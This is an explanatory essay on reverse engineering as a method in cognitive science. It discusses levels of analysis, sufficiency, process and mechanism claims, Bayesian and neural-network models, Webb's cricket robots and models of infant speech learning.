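# Reverse engineering as a scientific method: building systems that mimic the mind, and what they can show about it

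## What reverse engineering means in the study of the mind

In the study of the mind, reverse engineering means building a system that does what a natural system does, in order to learn about the natural one. The natural system is the *target*, such as a human infant or an adult who judges at a glance whether a pile of plates will fall. The built system is a *working model*, usually a computer program. Unlike a verbal theory or a diagram, it runs and produces the behaviour being studied. Researchers have built working models of language learning, of *naive physics* (the everyday, untaught grasp of how objects move, persist, fall and support each other) and of *naive psychology* (the everyday, untaught grasp of what other people want, believe and intend).

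Adults assume that a toy under a cloth is still there. The psychologist Jean Piaget called this understanding object permanence, and the evidence conflicts about when infants acquire it. At three and a half months, infants look longer at an impossible event involving a hidden object than at a possible one, which suggests that they expected the object to persist. Yet until about eight months, they fail to retrieve a toy that someone hides in front of them. One explanation is that young infants know the toy is there but cannot yet perform one action, such as pulling away a cloth, as a means to another. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this by training seven-month-olds in the necessary actions and then letting them try to retrieve visible or hidden toys. Although the actions were the same in both conditions, the infants still made more retrievals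 aimed at the toy when they could see it.

So a lack of skill could not be the full explanation, and the same researchers built a neural network (a kind of program described below) to try out another. A lower layer of the network registers the visible objects and their positions. A higher layer takes input from the lower one and from its own state a moment earlier, so it can keep a trace of an object after a screen covers it. The network uses this trace to predict what will come into view next, for example that the object will reappear if the screen moves aside. A mismatch between the prediction and what happens corresponds to an infant's longer look. The trace strengthens gradually as experience changes the connections in the network. On this account, knowledge of hidden objects comes in degrees, and a faint trace may be enough to prolong a look but too weak to guide a reach.

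The network produced both the early success and the later failure without a built-in principle of object permanence. This makes gradual strengthening a plausible explanation of what infants do, but does not yet show that it is the right one. Munakata and colleagues also looked for support outside the model, in recordings of neurons that stay partly active after the object they respond to has disappeared from view.

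### Three meanings of the term

The term comes from engineering. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross defined it for software in 1990, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces their definitions. Forward engineering goes from an abstract design to a physical system, while reverse engineering starts from the finished system, identifies its components and how they relate, and describes it "in another form or at a higher level of abstraction". A programmer who has lost the documentation for an old payroll program and works out from the code what it does is reverse engineering it, even if she builds nothing. According to IEEE's *Reverse engineering*, the aim is to understand an artifact, not to copy it. Chikofsky and Cross used a separate term, *reengineering*, for examining a system in order to "reconstitute it in a new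 form" and then implementing that form.

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) applied the term to the mind and defined it as interpreting an existing artifact by working out the design considerations behind it. In his example, which Hunt (2001) quotes at length in *Dennett*, Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic widget made by General Electric. Its engineers buy several of the widgets, run them, X-ray them, take them apart and ask why each part is there or why certain wires are so heavy. They assume that each such question has an answer. Dennett knew that this assumption is less safe for organisms. Human engineers isolate the parts of a machine from one another to prevent side effects, whereas natural selection has no foresight and sometimes keeps a useful side effect, so that one part ends up with several functions. Dennett wrote that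 artificial intelligence counts as reverse engineering when its purpose is to "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works".

That is a lot for one term to carry. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, separates three things people may mean when they call cognitive science reverse engineering:

- Researchers infer the function of a mental capacity from its structure. Evolutionary psychologists often do this when they ask what a trait was for.
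- Researchers decompose a cognitive system into parts. Miłkowski thinks this is true but close to trivial, since almost anyone who studies a complex system does it.
- Researchers rebuild the system in a new form and learn about it from the replica.

From here on, "reverse engineering" means rebuilding, the most demanding of the three senses. Plenty of good psychology doesn't involve rebuilding. Miłkowski's early example is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who broke human problem solving down into single operations that matched what people reported while they worked. They then wrote a program that carried out such operations in sequence, and compared its performance with people's reports and eye movements.

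Rebuilding only makes sense for capacities that survive a change of material. Nobody can make Swiss cheese out of transistors, as Miłkowski points out, but a computer can do arithmetic with transistors or vacuum tubes. Researchers can't always tell in advance which capacities will survive the change. Barbara Webb and her collaborators built a robot that finds its way to the chirps of male crickets, as a female cricket does. A cricket has four eardrums joined by a tube, which makes the direction of a sound much easier to pick out. Webb's group copied the ears physically, simulated the neurons on a computer, and at first gave the robot wheels, because legs were not critical to the question. If they had simulated the whole animal in software, they might have credited its brain with a lot of computation that its ears make unnecessary.

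The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux gives the most explicit definition for work on human development in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2016, published in the journal *Cognition* in 2018). He sets three conditions for a system that models how infants learn language. It must be *scalable*, so that it still works at the size and messiness of the real problem. It must run on *realistic* input, close to the signals that reach an infant's senses. And it must *mimic* what infants do, as shown by tests that people and machines both take. Munakata and colleagues' network for hidden objects meets these conditions only in part. They compared it with infants, but they fed it schematic scenes instead of the visual stream that an infant receives.

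### Levels of analysis and two kinds of equivalence

"Does what the target does" is ambiguous, and a good part of the disagreement about this method comes from that ambiguity. The usual way to resolve it comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three questions about any system that processes information. The first is what problem the system solves and why it solves that one, the second is what procedure it uses, and the third is what physical machinery carries out the procedure. Marr called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational *levels of analysis*, and illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, because fair billing requires addition. At the algorithmic level, it might represent the prices as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying as needed. At the implementational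 level, it might consist of metal gears or electronic circuits.

An answer at one level leaves the others largely open. Someone can know that a device adds without knowing how. Munakata and colleagues make this point by comparing infants to planets, which move in accord with Kepler's laws without consulting them. Infants may likewise behave in accord with a principle of object permanence without reasoning from it. Many researchers nonetheless start at the top. In *Modern Alchemy*, a critique of reverse engineering, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij quote the philosopher Carlos Zednik's description of the standard "top-down" strategy, in which researchers first specify a mathematical function that describes the system's behaviour and then work down to the mechanism.

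The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a related distinction in 1968 between two ways a simulation can match the thing it simulates. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also get from input to output by the same internal process. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for *n* = 100, and they agree for every other *n*, so comparing their answers can't tell them apart. They are only weakly equivalent, because they use different processes. Timing them might reveal the difference, since the first program slows down as *n* grows and the second hardly does.

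Whether two systems are strongly equivalent depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Miłkowski gives the example of two IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, which was a version of the 709 with transistors in place of vacuum tubes. Any program for one would run on the other and go through the same steps, so the two are strongly equivalent at the level of software. They are not equivalent at the level of electronics, because the 709 is slower and tubes fail in different ways from transistors. Whether that matters depends on the capacity being explained. If the capacity is executing the software, speed and breakdowns are irrelevant. If it includes finishing the job in a certain time, the machines have different capacities, and explaining the difference requires describing the tubes and transistors. Similarly, a model of *whether* a child expects a hidden toy to reappear can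 ignore details that a model of *how quickly* she reacts must include.

Miłkowski and Dupoux differ on how much equivalence the method needs. Miłkowski argues that only a strongly equivalent simulation explains anything about the target, because a weakly equivalent one proves only that the capacity could come about in some other way. Dupoux doesn't require the system to have the components that linguists describe, so long as it passes the same behavioural tests as people. The two positions suit different claims, which makes them easier to reconcile. If a system with no built-in grammar learned a language from what infants hear, that would refute the claim that such learning is impossible, whatever went on inside the system. Concluding that infants learn in the same way would require evidence about the process.

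### Bayesian models and neural networks

Most working models in this field belong to one of two families, or combine them. A *Bayesian model* treats the mind as weighing hypotheses against evidence. The modeller writes down a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each a *prior*, its probability before the evidence comes in. She also specifies how probable each possible observation would be if a given hypothesis were true, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule then yields the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis *h* once the data *d* are in:

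P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the data. That probability is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. For example, a toy may or may not be behind a screen. The screen tips backwards and stops halfway, which would happen 80 per cent of the time with a toy there and 5 per cent of the time without one. A learner who began with even odds should now believe the toy is there with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025), or about 94 per cent. One who began at 1 per cent should reach only about 14 per cent. A modeller can therefore use the prior to represent knowledge that she thinks infants have from the start. In its pure form, a Bayesian model is a proposal at Marr's computational level about which conclusions the evidence warrants.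 It is rarely a literal proposal about procedure, because realistic problems involve too many hypotheses for anyone to compute the sum exactly, and modellers who want a program that runs have to approximate it.

A *neural network* starts from much less. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or *weight*. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network's knowledge is stored in the weights, as Munakata and McClelland explain. The weights begin as more or less random numbers, and *training* adjusts them. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a network trained on 868 hours of video from cameras that young children wore. The training program takes two frames from the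 video, less than half a second apart. It gives the network the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second, cut into small square patches, and the network fills in the rest. The program then measures the error, the squared difference between the predicted picture and the real one. For every weight, it works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over very many frame pairs. The smaller version of the network has 170 million such adjustable numbers, and no one sets any of them by hand or tells the network what an object is.

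Modellers state most of their assumptions explicitly in a Bayesian model, as hypotheses and priors. With a neural network, their assumptions are built into the choice of architecture, training data and the error that training reduces, and they must find out afterwards what the network has come to represent.

### What building can prove

The intuition behind this method has a slogan, which the philosopher Fred Dretske used as the title of a 1994 essay, *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (reprinted as Dretske 2000). Dretske admitted that the slogan is false if taken literally, since a person may understand a device but be unable to build it because the materials are too expensive, her hands are clumsy, or the police will not let her. He still believed it "in the relevant sense of all the relevant words", but conceded that he could not specify that sense.

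Those practical obstacles aside, the principle is that anyone who understands a thing can make one. It follows that someone who cannot make one does not understand it, but being able to make one does not prove understanding. Miłkowski therefore calls the principle "just a negative test", which can expose a gap in a theory but cannot show that the theory is right.

Building a working system is a good way to find faults in a theory of the mind, because gaps in a verbal theory are hard to see. Dupoux gives an example from speech. According to a popular hypothesis, infants discover the consonants and vowels of their language by noticing which sounds cluster together. Algorithms based on this idea succeeded with tidy, artificial data. But when Dupoux and two colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on continuous recorded speech, it found fragments of about 30 milliseconds, far shorter than a consonant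 or a vowel. The program exposed an omission in the hypothesis, which didn't explain how infants divide the stream of sound into segments. However, to get any program running, its builders must add details that the theory doesn't specify, and as Miłkowski notes, a failure may lie in those additions.

Guest and colleagues reject the principle that understanding the mind implies being able to make one. They believe that making one is beyond any feasible computation, so they argue that the principle would mean no one could ever understand the mind. Their argument depends on the claim about feasibility and on taking "make one" to mean recreating human cognition, which is a far larger task than modeling how infants track a hidden toy.

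The opposite mistake, assuming that we understand something because we have built it, is more tempting. Dretske's son once assembled a television set from a kit by following the instructions, but he understood television no better afterward because he did not know what the parts did. People who train a neural network are in a somewhat similar position. They know its wiring, its training data and the rule for adjusting its weights because they specified them. But having built the network does not explain how the finished system, with its 170 million numbers, gets from one frame of video to the next.

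## Choosing the ability to explain and the claim to be tested

Before building a model, a researcher has to decide which ability it should reproduce and what its success would show. A female cricket, for example, walks towards a singing male. If the ability is finding the source of a sound, a robot passes by reaching a loudspeaker that plays the male's song. If it is finding a mate of the right species, the robot must also ignore the songs of other species. A researcher who studies how crickets walk would want the robot to pause and turn where they do. One robot may pass the first test and fail the others, so the claim that it "behaves like a cricket" is too vague to test.

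A model's success shows different things depending on the claim being tested. A *sufficiency claim* is the claim that a given starting design and a given input are enough to produce a capacity. To test it, the model must start with that design, receive that input and end up with the capacity, but its inner workings may differ from the mind's. *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?* (Webb, 2000) gives an example. Rats can find their bearings in a box, and one explanation is that they have a "cognitive map", an inner representation of the layout. Nolfi and Lund used a computer version of natural selection to develop a robot that managed the task without such a map. The task therefore doesn't require a map, though rats may still have one.

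Whether a system acquires an ability depends on its input as well as its design. Large language models train on trillions of words, whereas Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a human learner gets roughly 10 to 100 million. A model's fluent grammar therefore shows that its design is sufficient given trillions of words, but not that the same design would be sufficient given what a child hears.

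A *process claim* is the claim that the target produces the capacity by the same procedure as the model. It is a claim of strong equivalence because the intermediate steps must match as well as the results. The material and overall speed may differ.

A *mechanism claim* is the claim that the parts of the model correspond to physical parts of the target and interact as those do. To support it, a researcher needs evidence from inside the body, such as anatomy or neural recordings. Anything outside the claimed mechanism may differ, so a robot cricket can have wheels. In *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, Webb (2001) treats a model's structural accuracy and its match to the target's performance as separate dimensions.

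### A program that proves theorems

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presents a program, the Logic Theorist, as a theory of how people solve problems. It was one of the first working models of human thought. The program looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, which is about as hard as high-school geometry. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an already proved theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements under fixed rules. One rule, substitution, lets the program replace every *p* in "(*p* or *p*) implies *p*" with the same expression. The program tried one technique after another until it found a proof or gave up.

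The researchers gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38 of them, about half of those in less than a minute each. This established a sufficiency claim, that simple operations in a suitable order were enough to solve problems that had seemed to need something mysterious as well.

Newell and his colleagues thought that the Logic Theorist's success was strong evidence for their theory, even though they knew the standard warning that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". Their reason was that nobody had specified a rival that worked. The only alternative was to search through every possibility, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes.

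An argument of this kind is weak if it omits a plausible rival explanation. Philosophers and psychologists long argued that minds must manipulate symbols by rules, partly because neural networks couldn't freely recombine familiar elements as people do. Networks have since become much better at it. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They conclude that such abilities no longer show that human thought uses symbols. This doesn't establish that human thought uses some other process instead.

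Newell and colleagues also had some evidence about process. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step, taking about ten seconds. With the axioms alone, it failed. When the researchers added a single earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Earlier results help people too, but they would help almost any system that can reuse them, so this similarity is only weak evidence that people use the Logic Theorist's procedure in particular.

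A stricter test compares the steps that the program and a person take to reach the answer. The researchers could have the program print each subproblem it worked on and each method it tried, including the failures, and compare this record with what a person says while thinking aloud about the same problem. They distinguished thinking aloud from asking people to explain how their own minds work. A remark such as "maybe I can substitute something here" is a piece of behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, rather than the speaker's theory of her own thinking, and the researcher has to work out what it indicates.

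A program that works backwards from the theorem may arrive at the same proof as a student who works forwards from the axioms, but the process claim is false for that student. The claim becomes much more credible if the program and a student work on the same subproblems in the same order and abandon the same dead ends. The program's times across problems should also be proportional to the student's.

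In 1958 Newell and colleagues could compare their program with people only qualitatively, because they had no detailed human data on the same problems. They had also written the program to prove theorems, and expected many of its details to have no human counterpart. Newell and Simon later made a comparison with people's spoken reports and eye movements, which came much closer to a real test of process. But a person may do several things between two spoken remarks, and different programs can fill that gap differently.

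### Starting from the best solution

Newell and Simon looked for the steps people take to solve a problem, whereas a Bayesian modeller usually starts with the problem and asks what the best possible solution would be. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, treat this as the first stage of a top-down research strategy. The approach has its own textbook, *Bayesian models of cognition: reverse engineering the mind* (2024), edited by Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and Joshua Tenenbaum. Modellers of naive physics and naive psychology have used the same strategy.

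Zednik and Jäkel illustrate it with a simple experiment. A person sees white bars of different lengths and has to assign each one to category A or category B. Half of the bars come from each category. The lengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 cm in A and 12 cm in B, and a standard deviation of 1 cm in both, so the categories overlap. For a bar of *x* centimetres, Bayes' rule gives these odds:

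P(B | *x*) / P(A | *x*) = e^(2(*x* − 11))

At 11 cm the odds are even. At 12 cm they are about 7.4 to 1, or an 88 per cent probability of B. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore answer A below 11 cm and B above it. A model that responds optimally is an *ideal observer*.

People's answers usually change more gradually around 11 cm, and some people lean towards A. The modeller then revises her assumptions. Perhaps people can't see the difference between 11 and 11.1 cm, so she adds noise to the model's vision. Perhaps short bars are more common in everyday life, so leaning towards A makes sense outside the laboratory. Or perhaps A is the left-hand button and the person is left-handed, which makes A slightly easier to press. After each change, the behaviour counts as optimal for a slightly different problem.

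The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis object that this freedom lets Bayesian modellers fit almost any result, and call the resulting explanations "just-so stories". The objection is strong when the only evidence for an assumption is the behaviour it was meant to explain, and weaker when someone has checked the assumption separately. For example, Yang and Purves used a laser scanner to measure how far away objects are in everyday scenes, and found that some familiar illusions of space fit those distances.

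Even if the ideal observer fits a person's answers perfectly, it doesn't show how the person reached them. One person might calculate the probability of each category and choose the larger. Another might remember a length of 11 cm and check whether the bar is longer. Both would give the same answer for every bar, although the second never uses a probability. Some neuroscientists have inferred from near-optimal behaviour that neurons represent probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule. Zednik and Jäkel reject this inference because different procedures can produce the same behaviour. In their view, researchers can use the ideal observer to find procedures to test, but it is not evidence for any particular one.

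Researchers can also find candidates in statistics and machine learning. Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms that approximate the ideal way of learning categories. One of them, the *particle filter*, keeps a limited number of guesses and updates them as each example arrives, so the order of the examples can affect what it learns. Order also affects what people learn, which was the main evidence in favour of the particle filter. This evidence counts towards a process claim because order effects depart from the ideal in a way that a particular procedure would produce.

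Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose a direct test of whether people apply Bayes' rule. The test needs an ability of the right complexity. Memory for real events is so complex that too many models could explain it, while judging whether a striped patch tilts left or right is so simple that different models predict the same answers. They suggest keeping the patch but varying how common each tilt is, the reward for each answer and how visible the stripes are. With four settings for each factor, there are 64 conditions, across which rival procedures should lead to different answers.

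For example, if 80 per cent of the bars came from A, the best cutoff would move from 11 cm to about 11.7 cm. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to the correct probabilities should shift by that amount, and by the right amount in every other condition, whereas someone who adjusts a remembered length by a rough rule will probably get some conditions wrong. Xue and Rahnev report that, for judgements of how confident to be in what one has seen, several comparisons favour models in which confidence follows the strength of the sensory evidence, without Bayes' rule. They call these findings preliminary.

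### A robot with a cricket's ears

Webb's robots copy part of the animal's body. The song of a male *Gryllus bimaculatus*, a common laboratory cricket, has a frequency of 4.7 kilohertz and a wavelength of about 7 cm. The female's ears are only 1 to 2 cm apart, too close together for her to learn much about direction by simply comparing loudness. She can still tell direction because a tube joining her ears carries sound from each side of her body to the back of the opposite eardrum, which responds to the difference in pressure between its two faces.

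Webb and Reeve's *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* describes an electronic copy of the cricket's ears with two microphones 18 mm apart. The circuit delays the signal from each microphone by 53 microseconds, about a quarter of a cycle of the song, and subtracts it from the other microphone's signal.

Suppose the song comes from the left. It reaches the left microphone first and the right one about 53 microseconds later. On the left, the circuit subtracts a signal that is 106 microseconds late: 53 for the extra distance to the right microphone and 53 for the delay. That is half a cycle, so the peaks of one signal meet the troughs of the other, and subtracting them gives a strong response. On the right, both signals are 53 microseconds late, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

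The arrangement works best near the pitch of the song. At twice that frequency, 106 microseconds is a whole cycle, so the signals cancel on the left as well. When Webb's group played two songs of different pitch at once, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz, although it had no filter for pitch and no mechanism for choosing between songs.

The physical copy showed that the spacing of the female's ears and the delay between them could filter out the other frequencies. Scientists had supposed that a process in her brain did this, according to Times Higher Education's *How crickets don't get stumped in the night* (1997). A purely computational model that started with a loudness reading from each ear would have needed such a process. The copy supports a claim about the ear's mechanism because the parts of its circuit correspond to parts that anatomists can find in the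 animal.

The robot's early success with rhythm was more misleading. Male crickets sing in short pulses, and females prefer pulses that start about every 42 milliseconds. Biologists assumed that a female first recognises the rhythm and then finds its source. Webb's group built a robot that turned towards the side on which a simulated neuron fired first at the start of a pulse. The pulses in very fast songs blurred together, and slow songs gave the robot fewer pulses to respond to, so it turned most reliably towards songs with the right rhythm. Without a separate recognition process, the robot reproduced experimental results that biologists had taken as proof of one, and in 2000 Webb suggested that crickets might not need one either.

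Later experiments suggested that crickets don't steer as the robot did. If they did, they would turn towards whichever of two overlapping sounds started slightly earlier, but they didn't. They also began to steer within about 50 milliseconds of each pulse, too soon to have judged the rhythm, and turned towards chirps with the wrong rhythm when these were inserted into a correct song. The starts and ends of their walks suggested that a separate recognition process strengthens or weakens the steering over two to five seconds.

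Webb and Reeve rebuilt the robot's simulated nervous system with a fast path for steering and a slower path that recognises the rhythm and enables the fast one. The new version reproduced most of what crickets do when walking on a treadmill. In an open arena, the robot still drove in smooth curves, whereas crickets walk in nearly straight lines, pause and turn sharply.

The robot's method of recognising rhythm may also be wrong. It used simulated connections between neurons that weaken with repeated use. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* describes strong support for a different circuit in the cricket's brain. One path carries each pulse directly to a detector cell, and another delays it by the normal interval between pulses. If the song has the right rhythm, the delayed signal from one pulse arrives at the same time as the next pulse, and the cell responds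 strongly. How this recognition controls steering was still poorly understood when *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity* appeared. So there is much better evidence that the robot's ear works like a cricket's than that its brain does.

### Does the method assume good design?

A modeller who starts from the best solution to a task assumes that the target is well suited to that task, because otherwise the solution would be a poor guide to what the target does. *Reverse engineering the structure of cognitive mechanisms (2011)*, a commentary in favour of the approach, makes this assumption openly when it says that evolutionary psychology suggests which tasks human brains "were designed to solve" and Bayesian modelling describes possible solutions.

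The best-known objection comes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces left when a dome is set on rounded arches. They are a by-product of the arches, but those in St Mark's in Venice are so well decorated that a visitor might think the building existed for their sake. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake about organisms by inventing a purpose for every trait. Some mental abilities are certainly by-products, including reading, since writing is far too recent for the brain to have evolved for it.

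The philosopher Robert Richardson made a related argument against evolutionary psychology. To show that an ability evolved for a purpose, researchers need evidence about the ancestors who had it and those who didn't, and they can't get that evidence from the ability's present structure. David Danks, whom Zednik and Jäkel cite, adds that people might act optimally through historical accident, or because they have no other option. In either case, showing that their behaviour is optimal doesn't explain why they behave that way.

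The cricket supports both sides. Its hearing organs seem to have evolved from sensors for the position and movement of its own body, and the tube between them is part of its breathing system. An engineer who treated finding a sound's direction and selecting its pitch as separate tasks might have looked for two devices and missed that a single arrangement can do both. Yet the ear works very well, so a makeshift evolutionary history doesn't rule out good performance.

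Defenders of the method reply that it can work with a weaker assumption. Miłkowski points out that a reverse engineer may assume only that evolution *satisfices*, Simon's word for settling on something good enough, and cites the philosopher Daniel Gilman's defence of this view. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, keeps the idea of a best solution but takes into account the time and memory that thinking uses. The modeller looks for the procedure that gives the best results when both are limited, and this may well be a shortcut.

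Both replies make the assumption easier to believe, but each has a drawback. Many procedures are good enough for a given task, so requiring a good enough procedure narrows the search less than requiring the best one. And a modeller who can freely choose how much effort thinking takes has another way to make any behaviour look optimal, unless she measures that effort independently.

The dispute matters most for where hypotheses come from. A sufficiency claim depends on whether a system acquires the capacity, not on good design. A claim about process or mechanism can be right even if it began with a mistaken idea about design, as long as the system's steps or parts match the mind's.

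| Claim | Evidence it needs | Typical overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: this design and this input are enough | A system with that design acquires the capacity from that input | Concluding that the target works the same way, or that less input would do |
| Process: the target uses the same procedure | Matching steps, errors, order effects and relative times, in conditions where rival procedures differ | Inferring the procedure from correct or near-optimal answers |
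| Mechanism: the model's parts correspond to physical parts and interact as those do | Anatomy, recordings or experiments on the parts, as well as matching behaviour | Extending support for one part to the whole model |

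## Building a system that runs on the input a learner really gets

Once the ability and the claim are settled, the next step is to write the program. To meet two of Dupoux's conditions, it must work at full scale and on realistic input.

Dupoux insists on scale mainly because people are bad at predicting how opposing effects combine when they reason in words. A psychologist can propose that infants track statistics, or that parents help them by speaking clearly, without specifying how strong either effect is or how it combines with an opposing one, but a programmer has to specify both before the system can run. Dupoux gives three examples from language in which the result surprised researchers.

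### Three surprises about language

The first is the attempt to find consonants and vowels by clustering, known as *distributional learning*. The programs that succeeded used points drawn from bell curves or measurements people had taken by hand, so they never had to find where a vowel begins. Programs given continuous speech found only the 30-millisecond fragments described earlier.

The program groups pieces of consonants rather than whole ones because of the way people talk. A *b* consists of a moment of closed lips, a burst and a slide into the next sound, and the mouth prepares for each sound while it is still finishing the one before. As a result, the pieces are more uniform than the whole consonant. To learn whole consonants, a learner must divide the stream of speech, allow for the effects of neighbouring sounds and cluster the results, and she can't do any one of these properly without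 the other two.

Word meanings turned out to be easier to learn than expected. Programs can learn a surprising amount about them from text alone, although most people would say that a child learns *dog* by linking the word to dogs. The programs record which words occur near which others and give each word a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that words that occur near similar words get similar vectors. *Cup* and *mug* both occur near *coffee* and *wash*, so their vectors are close together and far from the vector for *cloud*. These distances agree well with people's judgements of how similar two words are. Abdellah Fourtassi and Dupoux could compute rough vectors even without a correct list of words or adult-like consonants and vowels, and then used the vectors to help sort out the sounds. For instance, if two slightly different strings of sound occur near the same words, they are probably two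 pronunciations of one word. When Dupoux wrote, no one had tested whether infants do anything like this.

The last example is the way parents talk to babies. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues observed in 1997 that parents pull vowels such as "ee" and "ah" further apart when they address an infant. Bogdan Ludusan, Dupoux and others tested the assumption that this makes speech easier to learn from by running a word-finding program on recordings of speech to children and speech to adults. The program did no better on the speech to children, and if anything slightly worse. Parents also pronounce each vowel less consistently when they talk to a baby, and how easily two vowels can be told apart depends on the gap between their averages relative to the spread within each. Suppose the gap is 4 units and the spread 2 in speech to adults, a ratio of 2. If the gap grows to 5 in speech to babies but the spread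 grows to 3, the ratio drops to about 1.7, and the vowels are harder to tell apart.

Infants may still benefit from such speech, for example because they pay more attention to it. But the wider gap, which was the verbal argument's only basis, is not enough to show that they do.

### Losing a foreign contrast without learning vowels and consonants

*Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) concludes that infants may well learn by clustering, but that what they learn may not be vowels and consonants. The failure of clustering on real speech, which had seemed to be evidence against distributional learning, may therefore not rule it out.

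Their test case was the English *r* and *l*, as in "rock" and "lock", which Japanese adults often confuse. At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants tell the two sounds apart about equally well, but by ten to twelve months the American infants are better. The usual explanation was that Japanese infants have by then formed a single consonant category covering both sounds.

The model takes raw recordings as input and describes the sound with 39 numbers every 10 milliseconds. It treats these descriptions as if they came from a large set of bell curves in 39 dimensions, and it adjusts the curves and their number to make the recordings as probable as possible. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each curve produced a new sound, with the curve's overall frequency as its prior. The model represents the sound as this list of probabilities, updated every 10 milliseconds.

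Schatz and colleagues trained some models on English and others on Japanese, each on 9 to 20 hours of speech. They tested the models on two recordings of "rock" and one of "lock", and counted an error whenever a model represented the second "rock" as closer to "lock" than to the first "rock". The Japanese models made many more errors than the English ones on *r* and *l*, but showed no similar weakness on *w* and *y*, which Japanese speakers can tell apart. The difference appeared after an hour of training and grew with more. Of 1,295 pairs of sounds from the two languages, about 82 per cent were easier to tell apart for a model trained on the language they came from.

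The researchers then examined what the models had learned and found more than ten times as many curves as the language has consonants and vowels. A typical curve was the best match for only about a quarter of one consonant or vowel's duration. When the same speaker repeated a word ten times, the models represented its middle sound in about two different ways, and across different speakers in about three. The curves did not correspond to vowels or consonants. A learner can therefore lose the ability to distinguish two foreign sounds without having formed the categories that were supposed to explain the loss.

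Researchers had counted short fragments as a failure when they compared them with a linguist's list of sounds. The fragments look less like a failure when compared with the behaviour of infants, who may not have learned the sounds on that list either. In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) find little direct evidence that infants learn such categories. They propose that infants learn a space in which some sounds lie further apart than others, but don't yet divide it into categories.

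The model matched infants only in the direction of the change; Schatz and colleagues did not try to reproduce its size. They also compared the model with infants on just one well-studied contrast, so Matusevych (2023) tested it on other contrasts in other languages. They trained the model on recordings of adults speaking to adults or reading aloud into good microphones, because no recordings from infants' homes were clear enough.

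### What the builder has to add

The theory that infants cluster sounds doesn't specify 39 numbers, a 10-millisecond step or bell curves, so the programmer had to choose them. In the 1960s the psychologist Nico Frijda worried about such ad hoc additions. When a program succeeds or fails, they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the theory or the added details are responsible.

Some additions are harmless conveniences, while others amount to new psychological claims. Chia-ying Lee and James Glass wrote a Bayesian program for finding the consonants and vowels in recorded speech. They built in the assumptions that each one has a beginning, a middle, an end and a typical duration, and that a language uses a few of them very often and many rarely. These assumptions direct the program to look for the right kind of unit. But for the program to model infants, they must also know all this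 or have some substitute for it.

Researchers can answer Frijda by testing each addition separately. They can change it and see whether the result holds. Schatz and colleagues trained their model on both read and spontaneous speech, and repeated the training on ten different subsets of the recordings, so their result can't depend on one lucky choice of data. Researchers can also look for evidence for the addition that is independent of the model's success. The spectral description Schatz and colleagues used assumes only basic hearing, which works soon after birth. If an addition passes neither test, the explanation remains in doubt, however well the program performs.

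This checking is harder with large networks and more urgent when they are trained on little data. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a language model receives only as much text as a child hears, the builder's choices of architecture, training procedure and starting weights largely determine the outcome. Realistic data don't make the network a realistic learner unless there are separate grounds for thinking that children share the biases these choices introduce.

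### Who selects the data

Dupoux calls everything that reaches the child's senses the *input*, and the part she learns her language from the *intake*. Modellers often skip the step from input to intake. They remove the noise, transcribe the words and give the program a clean file, so someone who already knows the language has solved part of the problem for it.

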